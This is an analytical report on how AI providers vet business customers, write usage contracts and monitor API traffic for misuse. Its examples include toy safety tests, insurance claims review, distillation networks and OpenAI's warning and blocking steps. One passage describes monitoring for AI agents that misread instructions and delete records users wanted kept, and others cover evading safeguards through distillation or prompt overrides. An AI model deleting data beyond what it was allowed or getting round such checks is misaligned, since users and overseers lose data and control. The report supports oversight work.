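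PIRG's single sign-up with each company was enough to show that, in early 2026, a self-described toy company could get access from four large providers without answering a question about children. Because a provider might question some applicants and not others, the results can't be used to estimate how many applicants get through or to rank the companies with much confidence. The researchers didn't run a real toy with thousands of users, which might have set off a later review. Large customers who buy through a sales team may also face closer questioning than people who fill in an online form. The researchers also didn't compare toys from vetted and unvetted makers, so we can't tell from this test how much harm the missing questions caused.

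Some of this has changed since March. Anthropic began its identity checks in April, and OpenAI's business check can now include questions about a company's activities or intended use. But OpenAI requires verification only for certain products, features and models, so a toymaker that uses none of them might never be verified.

PIRG's next round of toy tests also suggests a limit to what any sign-up form can reveal. In November, Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reported that two of seven chatbot toys had given PIRG's researchers sexually explicit answers and directions to dangerous objects. Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. One of the two, a plastic bunny that Alilo markets for children as young as three, had also failed the year before. Kumma, by contrast, now cut off inappropriate conversations, even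 in longer chats. A maker could truthfully declare that its product is a children's toy, describe its filters and still not know that they fail after a long conversation. To find that out, the provider would have to test the toy or ask for the maker's own test results before launch.

As a more modest first step, Cross told Landymore that an AI company should at least have a list of everyone who says they want to make a product for children. With such a list, the provider would know which few products to test, and compiling it would take only one extra question on a form. Some honest start-ups may be reluctant to describe an unreleased product to a provider that could compete with them, but a broad category and an age range would be enough.

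A customer's stated plan can be useful even if it is a lie, because the provider can later compare it with what the customer does. If an account registered for "recipe suggestions" sends thousands of requests for dating messages, the mismatch gives the provider a reason to ask questions.

### When the answers change

Any of these answers can go out of date. A company may get a new owner, move to another country or turn a tool for adults into one for children. OpenAI sometimes asks existing users for identification again, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions. Anthropic may ask for ID during routine checks or after a warning sign, such as access from an unsupported region or unauthorised resale. Since 8 July 2026, its privacy policy has also covered ID checks for some accounts that Anthropic has flagged but not banned. In SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy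 policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson described these checks as a way for a small group of users to appeal.

Most of these triggers depend on something the provider can observe in an account, but a takeover may leave no trace there. If the homework company's founders sold 70% of it to a firm in an excluded country, the app would keep sending the same sort of requests. The provider could find out by rechecking company registers every few months, which it could largely automate. A new product would be harder to detect, and the provider would probably depend on the customer to report it or answer questions about it, which the contract can require.

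A repeat check can also do more damage than a first one, because an existing customer may lose a working service rather than just a plan for one. EconoTimes described posts from 11 November in which some Claude users said their work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had been interrupted. A business customer in the same position would have to explain an outage to all its end users. For a routine check, the provider can avoid this by setting a deadline and leaving access in place until then. Immediate suspension makes more sense when there is already evidence of serious harm.

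### Verified access programmes

In a verified access programme, a provider vets a customer to decide whether to remove restrictions. A defender who will fix a software flaw may send the same request as an attacker who will exploit it, and a classifier that blocks both makes the model less useful to the defender. The provider therefore relies on evidence about the customer.

Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with certain safeguards lifted. Anthropic had run a narrower scheme in April, Project Glasswing, giving an earlier model to about a dozen named partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

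OpenAI has accepted applications from a wider group. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, which began in February 2026, individuals can apply by verifying their identity and companies can request access for a whole team. It has also offered less restricted models to vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences.

A provider that invites well-known organisations needs little evidence from them, because it can already judge their work and security. But it is unlikely to invite small firms and independent researchers, who find many software flaws. An application scheme can include them, but the provider then relies more on documents, and an ID card doesn't show that someone is a competent defender. Published work, a client's written permission to test a system, or an employer's confirmation would be stronger evidence. In biology, a provider could ask which laboratory will do the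 work and whether its biosafety committee has approved it. An applicant without a laboratory may still have a good reason to want access, such as writing software for one, so a fixed list of required documents will exclude some legitimate users.

The provider should unlock only the capabilities that the applicant's evidence justifies. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, doesn't need unrestricted answers about biological viruses. Under OpenAI's general rules, approval for one product doesn't automatically activate another, and some models need a separate review and a list of approved users. Naming individual users makes it easier to remove one person without closing the organisation's account. An account with this access is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one, so the provider should check the applicant's security as carefully as its purpose.

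Counts of admissions and refusals would help outsiders judge such programmes only if providers also gave the reasons for their decisions. A high refusal rate could mean that many attackers had applied, or that the provider was turning away legitimate small firms.

### How much scrutiny each applicant needs

Fully vetting every applicant would be expensive, and most of the businesses refused would be honest. Suppose that 10,000 businesses apply, ten of them intend serious harm, and a thorough check catches 80% of the harmful applicants but also refuses 2% of the honest ones. The provider would refuse eight harmful applicants and about 200 honest ones, so only about one refusal in 26 would be correct.

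Now suppose the provider can pick out the 500 riskiest applications with a few simple questions, and that these include six of the ten harmful ones. Checking only those 500 would stop about five harmful applicants and ten good ones, so roughly one refusal in three would be correct. However, about three harmful applicants would get in who would have failed if the provider had checked everyone. These figures are invented, but they show why the first sorting matters as much as the accuracy of the later check.

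A provider can sort applicants by how bad the harm could be, how many people the product will reach, and how much the model can do. Three hypothetical applicants, all honest as far as anyone knows, can illustrate this.

| Applicant | Worst plausible harm | Reach | Model needed | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework app for children | Sexual content or advice on self-harm | Possibly millions of children | An ordinary one | Business records, questions about ages and safeguards, a product test before launch |
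| Internal tool at a bank | Leaked client data, or misuse of a stolen key | A few thousand staff | An ordinary one | Business records, a named person responsible, account security |
| Biology start-up | Help in making a dangerous pathogen | Ten scientists | A highly capable one with fewer restrictions | Identity of each user, ownership, laboratory and biosafety evidence |

The main risk with the homework app is that a well-meaning company has built something unsafe. Checking the founders' passports would reveal very little about that risk, so the provider should focus on the product. It could ask for the age range, the system prompt and the company's plan for responding if a child mentions self-harm, then hold some long conversations with the app to see whether its safeguards keep working. A pilot with 500 pupils could begin sooner than a national launch, because fewer children would be at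 risk if something went wrong.

A regulated bank building a tool for its staff is easy to identify, and the users are adults whom the bank can discipline. The provider can approve the bank quickly after confirming that the application really comes from it and not from a fraudster using its name. More questions about the bank's purpose would add little. If the bank later opened the tool to its retail customers, the provider should review the tool again, because it would then have millions of users, some of them vulnerable.

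**The biology start-up.** A provider should scrutinize an applicant more closely when the worst harm is extreme, however few people have access. This start-up has only ten users, but one of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If the provider multiplied harm by reach, it would wrongly rate the start-up as safer than the homework app. The start-up could use an ordinary model, with the usual safeguards, to draft grant applications on the day it signs up, and go through the full review only when it asks for the restricted biology features.

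The provider can't permanently assign any of the three to a level, because models improve. An ordinary model next year may be able to do what only a restricted one can do now. When the provider upgrades the model behind an existing account, it may need to vet the customer again even if the customer hasn't changed.

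## Writing the contract

Sign-up checks cover a business only as it is when it applies, so the contract sets rules for what it does afterwards and gives the provider grounds to act if it breaks them. Most customers click to accept standard terms rather than negotiate, and Anthropic's commercial terms bind even a customer that starts using the service without clicking.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Services Agreement. The current version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. The May 2025 version and an April 2026 version for US federal agencies have the same wording on accounts, end users and restricted uses, so these core rules have probably changed little since May 2025.

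### What the customer may do

When a business builds products on Anthropic's models, clause D.2 of Anthropic's terms makes the usage policy part of the contract. Anthropic can therefore change the list of forbidden uses without renegotiating every contract. It published the latest version of the policy on 8 October 2026, and customers had to comply from 12 November. This is the fifth version since September 2023 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*).

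Anthropic's *Usage Policy* starts with bans that apply to everyone, such as those on malware, weapons and scams. It then sets extra requirements for high-risk uses, and finally guidelines for particular products, such as a rule that public chatbots must tell people they are talking to an AI. The policy restricts uses rather than industries, so a debt collector can be a customer but can't use the model for abusive debt collection. Anthropic therefore can't tell from a customer's industry whether it complies.

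A new version can loosen rules as well as tighten them. Rijo reported that the November policy dropped a ban on personalised campaign targeting and stopped treating automatically generated news as high-risk. The policy also gained a section on deceptive campaigns, which covers fake reviews and networks of websites meant to influence search engine and AI answers. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. A marketing agency that last read the policy in 2024 could now be breaking it without knowing.

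Providers' rules also differ. Google bans products aimed at under-18s, while OpenAI lets minors use its services with a parent's or guardian's consent. If one provider's rules exclude a toymaker, it can go to another provider.

### High-risk decisions and machines

Anthropic's high-risk requirements apply when a customer uses a model to give individuals advice or make decisions about them in any of 11 areas, including medicine, credit, employment and insurance. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the requirements to consumer-facing output and exempted dealings between businesses, but the current policy has no such limit. An employer that uses a model to rank job candidates must therefore follow the requirements even if no candidate sees the ranking.

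A qualified person must review the recommendation before it reaches the individual or takes effect, and must have the authority to change it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the recommendation, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The customer must tell the individual clearly that AI helped produce the advice or decision.

These rules don't cover general information, so the supermarket's assistant can explain how a painkiller works. But before it could tell a particular shopper how many tablets to take alongside her other medicines, a qualified person would have to review the answer. For a free shopping assistant, this amounts to a ban on such advice, since the chain won't pay a pharmacist to check every reply.

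Anthropic added separate rules for machines in 2026. If the supermarket lets a model steer a robot cart around its warehouse, a qualified person must be able to watch the cart and stop it at any time. The cart must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic, which makes it safer for Anthropic to cut off a customer whose machines are running. Any speed limit must be built into the cart or a controller that works independently of the model's output. Writing "never exceed walking pace" in the system prompt wouldn't be enough, because the model might ignore the instruction or an attacker might override it.

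### An insurer that pays some claims and refuses others

Suppose a home insurer receives 1,000 claims a week. A model reads each claim, its photographs and the policy terms, then recommends paying 700 in full, paying 200 in part and refusing 100.

Anthropic waives human review for a few kinds of decision that are "wholly favorable to the individual", including paying an insurance claim. Where the law permits, the insurer can therefore pay the 700 claims automatically. A reduced payment doesn't count as wholly favourable, so a qualified claims handler must review the other 300. The exception waives only the review, so the insurer should still tell all 1,000 claimants that it used AI.

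This exception is sensible because a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to repair a roof, while a wrong payment mostly costs the insurer money. Other policyholders may pay higher premiums if fraudsters learn which descriptions bring automatic payment, so the insurer might want to limit automatic payments to small claims. The exception also covers certain favourable decisions about healthcare and public benefits, but not loan approvals. Anthropic doesn't explain why it leaves out loans, though a loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it.

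Some claims are harder to classify. If every claimant has to bear the first $250 of a loss, a payment of $3,750 on a $4,000 loss probably doesn't need review, because Anthropic exempts fixed rules that leave the model no judgement. A handler does have to review the payment if the model reduces it based on its own assessment of the carpet's age. The policy is less clear about a claim that the model sends to a fraud queue, where it waits for two months. The delay causes the claimant much of the harm of a refusal, even though nobody has formally decided the claim.

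Human review can also become a formality. A single handler working a 37-hour week would have about seven minutes for each of the 300 files. Anthropic requires a meaningful review but sets no minimum time. The provider may be able to see the claim and the recommendation but not what the handler did next, so it could ask the insurer how long handlers spend on each file and how often they overturn the model. A low overturn rate could mean that handlers approve everything or that the model is usually right. To tell which, the insurer could add a few files with deliberate errors to the queue and count how many the handlers catch. The insurer could report all these figures without naming any claimants.

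The claimant probably couldn't enforce the review requirement, because she has no contract with Anthropic. Unless insurance law gives her a similar right, she depends on Anthropic to discover a violation and act on it.

### Answering for end users

Clause D.5 makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, and D.2 requires its end users to follow the usage policy too. The shopper has probably never heard of that policy, but if she used the supermarket's assistant to write phishing emails, the chain would be responsible. The chain therefore has good reason to copy the policy's main bans into its own app's terms, so that it can close her account if she breaks them. Anthropic's commercial terms don't expressly require this.

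Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the customer must not permit end users to break the rules. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add a true flow-down duty for a feature that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. The customer must disclose that the speech is AI-generated and must require its end users to do the same. If a software company uses this feature to build a tool for estate agents, it must require the agents to label the voice too. OpenAI has no contract with the agents for this tool, so it depends on the software company to notice when one of them leaves the label off.

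Customers also make some promises about end users that they can't realistically check. Under OpenAI's agreement, the supermarket promises that none of its end users is in a country under US embargo or on a restricted-party list. A chain with two million shoppers is unlikely to check each of them. The promise helps OpenAI shift responsibility to the chain but doesn't ensure that anyone checks.

Clause D.2 also requires customers to cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. This is probably the most useful clause for supervision, because Anthropic can ask about things that don't appear in the traffic, such as whether children use an app. A customer that refuses a reasonable request breaks the contract, so Anthropic can act without first proving misuse. But the clause sets no deadline and doesn't let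 Anthropic enter an office or interview staff, and a dishonest customer can lie. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires accurate account information but contains no general duty to answer questions about use.

### Resale and competing products

Clause D.4 forbids customers from reselling Anthropic's services without its approval. OpenAI's agreement bans reselling or leasing access to an account, and trading API keys. Neither agreement precisely defines the difference between reselling a model and selling a product built on it. A website that passes every request to Claude unchanged and adds 20% to the price is clearly reselling, and a household-advice assistant is clearly a product, but a general writing app falls somewhere in between.

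The ban on resale helps a provider supervise its customers, because a reseller's account can mix traffic from many businesses that the provider has never vetted. A customer that the provider has cut off can also return through a reseller. Anthropic's usage policy separately forbids giving access to anyone Anthropic has banned, but a reseller can follow that rule only if it knows who has been banned.

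D.4 also forbids customers from using the service to build a competing product or train a competing model. One objection is that this protects Anthropic's sales rather than the public. Anthropic sells a coding tool, so a start-up that builds its own coding tool on Claude might be in breach even if the tool is safe. The start-up would have to plan for enforcement even if it never came.

The safety argument is stronger for the part about training models. A developer can send a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. The copy may gain much of the original's ability without its safeguards, and the provider can't monitor the copy or switch it off. But a rule aimed at this danger would apply whether or not the copy competed with the provider, and it wouldn't restrict the coding start-up. Anthropic's usage policy is already closer to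 such a rule, because it forbids training an AI model on Claude's outputs without authorisation.

OpenAI's agreement bans using outputs to develop competing models but allows models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as the customer doesn't distribute them. The ban on distribution looks commercial, since distributing a spam filter doesn't make it dangerous. So the objection seems right about much of what these clauses cover, but not about distillation.

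The ban on competing products can also discourage honest answers. If Anthropic asks the start-up what it's building, a truthful reply may reveal a breach of D.4. Anthropic's confidentiality clause limits how it may use the reply, but the start-up can't easily check whether Anthropic complies. Anthropic could get more honest answers by promising not to use safety enquiries to enforce the ban.

### Who pays when somebody sues

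If someone sues Anthropic over a customer's product, clause K.2 may require the customer to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. This indemnity covers claims related to inputs, or to use that broke the usage policy, the service-specific terms or D.4. Suppose the shopper injured by the cleaning fumes wins a case against Anthropic. If the chain's use of the assistant broke the policy and led to the injury, the chain would probably have to pay. Even if the chain followed every rule, Anthropic could argue that the claim relates to the shopper's question, which counts as an input. The chain could reply that the fault lay in the answer, and that the indemnity excludes any part of the claim that arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law.

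OpenAI's May 2025 agreement is tougher on customers, who must cover claims related to their applications or to any inputs and outputs, even if they broke no rule. In return, both providers protect customers against some claims that the model or its output infringes intellectual property. OpenAI withdraws its protection for outputs if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety or filtering features, which gives customers a financial reason to leave those features on. A provider could offer similar terms for injury claims.

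Clause L.3 limits most claims between Anthropic and a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and rules out claims for lost profits and other indirect losses. The cap doesn't apply to the indemnities. OpenAI's current agreement also has a 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

Suppose a toymaker paid Anthropic $6,000 last year and then broke the usage policy. If Anthropic spent $80,000 investigating, it could recover at most $6,000. If a family won $2 million from Anthropic because of the breach, the toymaker would owe the full amount under the indemnity, but it might have only $50,000 in the bank. The indemnity is therefore a much weaker threat to a small toymaker than to a supermarket chain, even though the toymaker may well be the riskier customer.

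A provider could ask small firms with sensitive products to carry liability insurance, which neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires. But insurance won't cover everything. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic had disclosed uncapped indemnities of its own and warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

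### What the standard terms leave out

Neither company's standard agreement contains any of the four duties below. Extra terms for a particular feature, or a large customer's negotiated contract, may add some of them.

| Missing duty | Closest duty in the standard terms | What the provider could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Allow on-site audits | Answer reasonable questions (Anthropic only) | Ask for records and test results |
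| Report harm to end users | Report a compromised account | Follow complaints, news and court cases |
| Test for safety before launch | Judge whether outputs suit the purpose | Buy the finished product and test it |
| Name the model publicly | Disclose that AI is involved (Anthropic's policy) | Keep its own list of customers' products |

OpenAI's agreement provides for audits of OpenAI, not of its customers, who can ask once a year for an independent auditor's report on the company's security. Visiting every customer would be too expensive for a provider, and a visit to the supermarket's offices would reveal little that its app doesn't. But at the insurer, an auditor could see whether claims handlers read the files. A right to visit would therefore be worth having for a small number of customers, even if the provider rarely used it.

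The most serious gap is probably that customers have no duty to report harm. Anthropic's commercial terms require a customer to tell it promptly if the customer believes somebody has compromised its account, but don't require the customer to report that its product has injured a child. The usage policy only invites people to report harmful outputs. Yet the customer may be the first company to know of a death that the provider would have to report under the EU's code.

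A clause could require customers to report deaths and serious injuries within, say, three days. Most customers would never have anything to report, so the clause wouldn't burden them. Those with an incident to report might still stay quiet, since a report could give the provider evidence for an indemnity claim against them. The provider could make reporting less risky by copying the EU code's rule that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

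Both companies leave it to the customer to test whether the model's answers are suitable. A toymaker could try a dozen questions, keep no record and truthfully say it had tested the model. For a children's product, the contract could instead require the customer to run some long test conversations before launch and send the provider the results.

Customers don't have to name the model either. Anthropic's policy lets them disclose that they use AI without saying whose. OpenAI's agreement bars both sides from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. A parent who hears a toy give dangerous advice may therefore not know which provider to tell, and PIRG had to rely on what toymakers claimed about their models. Businesses have reasons for keeping the model private, such as hiding a supplier from competitors. The main providers could work around this by sharing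 one address for complaints. A parent would send in the toy's name, and the provider that supplied the model could recognise the toy from its records.

Even without these clauses, a provider can buy a product and test it, as PIRG did. It can also read customer reviews and listen to a company's former employees. The evidence doesn't have to be proof. Rijo points out that Anthropic's policy now lets the company act when it suspects a breach, whereas the previous version referred to learning of one. Stolen credentials are harder to catch because the customer may not notice the theft, and Anthropic considers such thefts difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

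Outside testing works badly for internal tools. Testers can't buy an insurer's claims system, for example, and a claimant who is refused sees only a letter. The provider depends heavily on the customer's answers about such tools, so audit and reporting clauses would add the most to these contracts.

### Who can negotiate

A small customer has little choice about these terms. Anthropic can change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, and a customer that objects can leave. Larger buyers can get different terms. OpenAI's agreement for US federal agencies, which the General Services Administration approved on 30 April 2026, keeps nearly the same restrictions on use but gives OpenAI fewer ways to enforce them. It removes the agency's duty to indemnify OpenAI and OpenAI's right to suspend the service simply because the agency broke a policy. These changes don't all reflect bargaining power,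 since US law generally prevents agencies from promising open-ended indemnities.

The US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to change the rules themselves, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk to national security, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which listed other government agencies and federal contractors among those affected. An ordinary customer that dislikes a usage policy can only take its own business elsewhere, while the department could put a supplier's sales to other customers at risk.

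The department can argue that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its armed forces lawfully use what they buy. In Anthropic's favour, a company can normally refuse to sell for purposes it considers dangerous, and the law may not yet address the surveillance that AI makes possible. Anthropic's refusal is mostly an inconvenience if the department can get a comparable model elsewhere, but otherwise one company's contract limits what a government can do.

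Anthropic's general policy, which took effect in November, still bans developing weapons and tracking people without their consent. But it lets Anthropic agree different restrictions with certain government customers if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. The policy offers private businesses no equivalent beyond the verified access programmes.

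## Watching how the model is used

A provider that forbids phishing in its contracts still has to notice when a customer's account starts producing it. Monitoring usually runs in stages, starting with automated systems that look for odd patterns in an account's activity and score its requests and answers. The provider then groups the alerts by customer, and its staff review the accounts that look worst. An outside report can start a review at any point.

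### Signals that don't require reading anything

A provider must count requests to bill for them, so it already knows how much each customer uses, which models the customer calls and when. It also knows who pays and which network addresses the requests come from. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four measure the text processed in each request and can trace requests to an account.

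A change in how an account is used can reveal more than the account's size. The supermarket's assistant might be busy before dinner and quiet at night. If its key suddenly sends thousands of requests at 4 a.m. from another country, somebody may have stolen it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals stole a company's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

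Payment records can also reveal that a customer is being deceptive, for example when one card pays for 40 accounts whose owners claim to be unrelated. Anthropic bans the use of stolen payment methods and automated account creation, so it can act on such evidence regardless of what prompts the customer sends to the model.

Providers sometimes spot suspicious accounts by how much data they extract. In late 2024, Microsoft's security team noticed accounts pulling large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*. After investigating, both companies blocked the accounts because they suspected distillation.

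But a customer can hide its volume by splitting it across accounts. The radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported that Anthropic had accused operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba of distilling Claude through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts between May and July 2026. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of fewer than 900 per account. A small shop's chatbot could send that many. According to Ansari, Anthropic's lowest listed usage tier allowed 50 requests a minute. That is 72,000 a day, so the limit wouldn't have stopped a typical account in the network.

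The provider therefore has to find links between the accounts, such as a shared card, sign-ups within minutes of each other or changes in behaviour at the same time. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Hundreds of unrelated customers rarely switch in the same proportions, although many honest companies also try new models on the first day.

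Links between accounts can also mislead, because several start-ups may share an office network or an agency may have set up all their accounts. The Tech Outlook's *DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax accused of extracting Claude’s capabilities* describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Some of those customers may not have known they were buying from an unauthorised reseller.

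### Scoring requests and answers

Classifiers analyze the text itself. A provider might use one to score each exchange for likely misuse from 0 to 1 and flag anything above 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch more misuse but also flag more legitimate work. Scoring the answer as well as the request helps because an innocent question can produce a dangerous answer, and an alarming question can be fairly harmless if the model refuses to answer it.

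Recognising known material is much easier than judging something new. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known files, and 2,018 came from a classifier for previously unknown material. Scam messages and bad medical advice seldom match a stored file, so the provider has to rely on classifiers that judge meaning.

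A classifier's alert can also change how the provider treats an account's other requests. In June 2026, OpenAI explained that if an account had recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that looked risky, everything it sent to certain models could temporarily face extra checks. For a business with a million end users, a few people's questions could slow the product for everyone. By late July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer included this explanation, so it is unclear whether the account-wide checks continue.

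Both versions state that a notice about extra checks doesn't mean OpenAI has found a violation. Anthropic says the same about blocked outputs, so a customer with 500 blocked requests hasn't necessarily broken a rule 500 times.

OpenAI runs a separate monitoring system for agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as editing files or moving data. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes checks for an agent that misreads its instructions and, for example, deletes records the user wanted to keep. The business customer can receive alerts on its own server and compare the agent's actions with its instructions. The system reviews actions after the agent takes them, so an alert may arrive after the records are gone. Requests through the older Chat Completions API are not monitored this way, though other safety checks still apply.

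### From an alert to a decision

One alert means little without the customer's other traffic. Forty flagged requests out of 2 million would be unremarkable for the supermarket, but 40 out of 50 from a week-old account would deserve a quick look. A provider that considers only the rate could miss a serious problem inside a large account, so it should also check whether the supermarket's 40 all came from the same end user.

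A human reviewer can then compare the flagged exchanges with the system prompt, the customer's stated business and its earlier behaviour. This comparison matters most when honest and dishonest people make the same requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an operation whose members asked for help with browser extensions, Mac software and cryptocurrency wallets. Many of the requests could have come from ordinary programmers and were suspicious mainly because of who made them. OpenAI disabled the accounts and shared technical details with partners.

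Outsiders can supply evidence that a provider lacks about who a user is. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had described publicly. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, a match OpenAI could make without scoring any prompts.

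Users can also report problems. Anthropic accepts reports of harmful outputs by email. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises businesses to give their users an easy way to report problems and to have a person monitor the reports. But those reports go to the business, and a careless business may never pass them on to OpenAI.

### OpenAI's warning sequence

OpenAI publishes the steps it takes when a business's traffic looks dangerous:

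1. Classifiers sort requests by risk.
2. If an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
3. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to the model.

OpenAI doesn't specify how many requests count as "repeatedly". This makes it harder for an attacker to stay just under the limit, but it also prevents an honest business from knowing how close it is to the limit.

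The week's notice gives an honest business time to close its dishonest users' accounts, but it also lets a scam company operate for another week. OpenAI can depart from this practice, since it also warns that it may limit access or block an account over suspicious activity.

The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Safety checks* has the same three steps as the late November version. Since June, OpenAI has extended safety identifiers to image generation and added notifications that warn the business's own support or investigation team about a particular end user. The notifications may be the more useful change, because an email to whoever opened the account could sit unread for a week.

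Under OpenAI's separate rules for cybersecurity, described in *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily withdraw access to its riskier models while it reviews suspicious activity. It admits that it sometimes flags legitimate security research. These rules also include a seven-day period, but it appears to be the length of the restriction rather than a warning period. A customer that needs access sooner has to contact support.

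### Blocking one end user

Safety identifiers let OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the whole business. The business normally creates the identifier by hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a string that looks random. The same username or address always produces the same string, so OpenAI can recognise a returning user without receiving either. Someone who already has a list of usernames or addresses could hash each one and look for a match, but the business can prevent this by adding a secret value before hashing.

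For visitors who haven't logged in, the business can send a code for the session instead. The same person may then get a new code on the next visit, so a block could last only until they reopen the app.

Suppose one of the supermarket's two million shoppers asks how to grow a dangerous bacterium. OpenAI may delay the answer while it runs more checks, and the shopper sees the answer only if it passes. When OpenAI is highly confident that a shopper has broken its rules, it blocks the shopper's identifier, and every later request with that identifier returns an error. OpenAI currently uses these blocks for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

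As of late November, OpenAI still couldn't lift a block on an individual identifier. If the shopper turned out to be a biology teacher preparing a lesson, the supermarket could give her a new identifier, but OpenAI expects businesses to stop blocked users from returning through new accounts, so an honest business has no clear way to correct the mistake. The cybersecurity rules are less strict, since OpenAI restricts an individual user only temporarily, after human review and warnings.

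User identifiers remain optional. OpenAI recommends them for products where individual users interact with a model, and under the cybersecurity rules a business that doesn't send them risks losing access for all its users. That risk gives a company with a million users a strong incentive to send identifiers, but the incentive is weak for a developer who is the only user.

A dishonest business could also attach a new code to every request, so that one person's heavy misuse looked like thousands of people asking one question each. OpenAI could still notice that almost nobody seemed to return to the product, but it couldn't tell from the codes how many real people were using it.

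Codes can also get lost when a request passes through another company. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests on to AI models, and its *Safety identifiers* explains how customers can send the codes to OpenAI through the gateway. If an intermediary left them out, OpenAI would have trouble telling one customer's users from another's.

### Why most alerts are wrong

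As with sign-up checks, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. In a hypothetical example, a provider has 100,000 business customers, 50 of whom are abusive. Its detector catches 95% of the abusive customers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. A second, more careful review keeps 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the wrong ones.

| Stage | Abusive customers | Honest customers | Total | Share that are abusive |
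|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 | 0.05% |
| Flagged by the detector | 47.5 | 999.5 | 1,047 | 4.5% |
| Still flagged after review | About 43 | About 20 | About 63 | 68% |

If the provider suspended everyone the detector flagged, it would suspend roughly 1,000 honest businesses along with 47 or 48 abusive ones. After the second review, about two in three of the remaining flags are correct. The provider still misses about seven of the 50 abusive customers. The detector never flagged two or three of them, and the reviewers cleared the rest.

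At one hour per customer, the second review of 1,047 customers would take one person about half a year. Reducing wrong flags would save far more of this time than catching the last few abusers would. If the detector caught all 50 abusers but wrongly flagged as many honest customers as before, only 4.8% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 95% of abusers but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest customers, about a third would be right.

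The calculation also covers only one round of checks. If the provider repeated the checks every month with the same results, about 20 honest businesses would still be wrongly flagged after review each month. That would be 240 in a year if they were different businesses each time, but some would probably be the same. A security firm that studies malware will look suspicious every month, so a provider should record why it cleared a customer and take that into account next time.

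The second reviewer also needs information beyond the passages the classifier flagged. Reviewers who see only those passages may repeat the classifier's mistakes, which would make the share of correct flags lower than in the table. If the provider is still unsure about a customer after the review, asking about its product would do much less harm than suspending it by mistake.

### What the published figures count

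Providers don't publish the numbers needed to replace these hypothetical ones. Anthropic comes closest with its half-yearly totals of banned accounts, including those for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and the second half (Anthropic, 2026). It added the latest figures in July 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
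| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These totals combine businesses and consumers. A bank with 5,000 staff on one account and a student on a free plan would each count once. Anthropic gives no separate figure for business customers, so the table doesn't show how many of them it banned.

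Bans rose almost eightfold in half a year, which could reflect more misuse, better detection, more users or a few networks that opened thousands of accounts. The higher success rate on appeal may mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. That rate can't be used as the error rate for all bans, because most banned users never appealed. Some were fraudsters with no case, and others may have been honest people who gave up.

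Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers certain features of Claude.ai, the company's own chatbot, but not the products that businesses build on the API.

Threat reports give more detail about fewer cases. Some offenders in Anthropic's September 2026 report were businesses in a loose sense, including commercial spyware vendors and a network of fake dating apps. But Anthropic chose the most notable cases and warns that they aren't typical. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts and contains no figures on API customers. The people behind one group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company, which suggests that businesses can misuse consumer products too.

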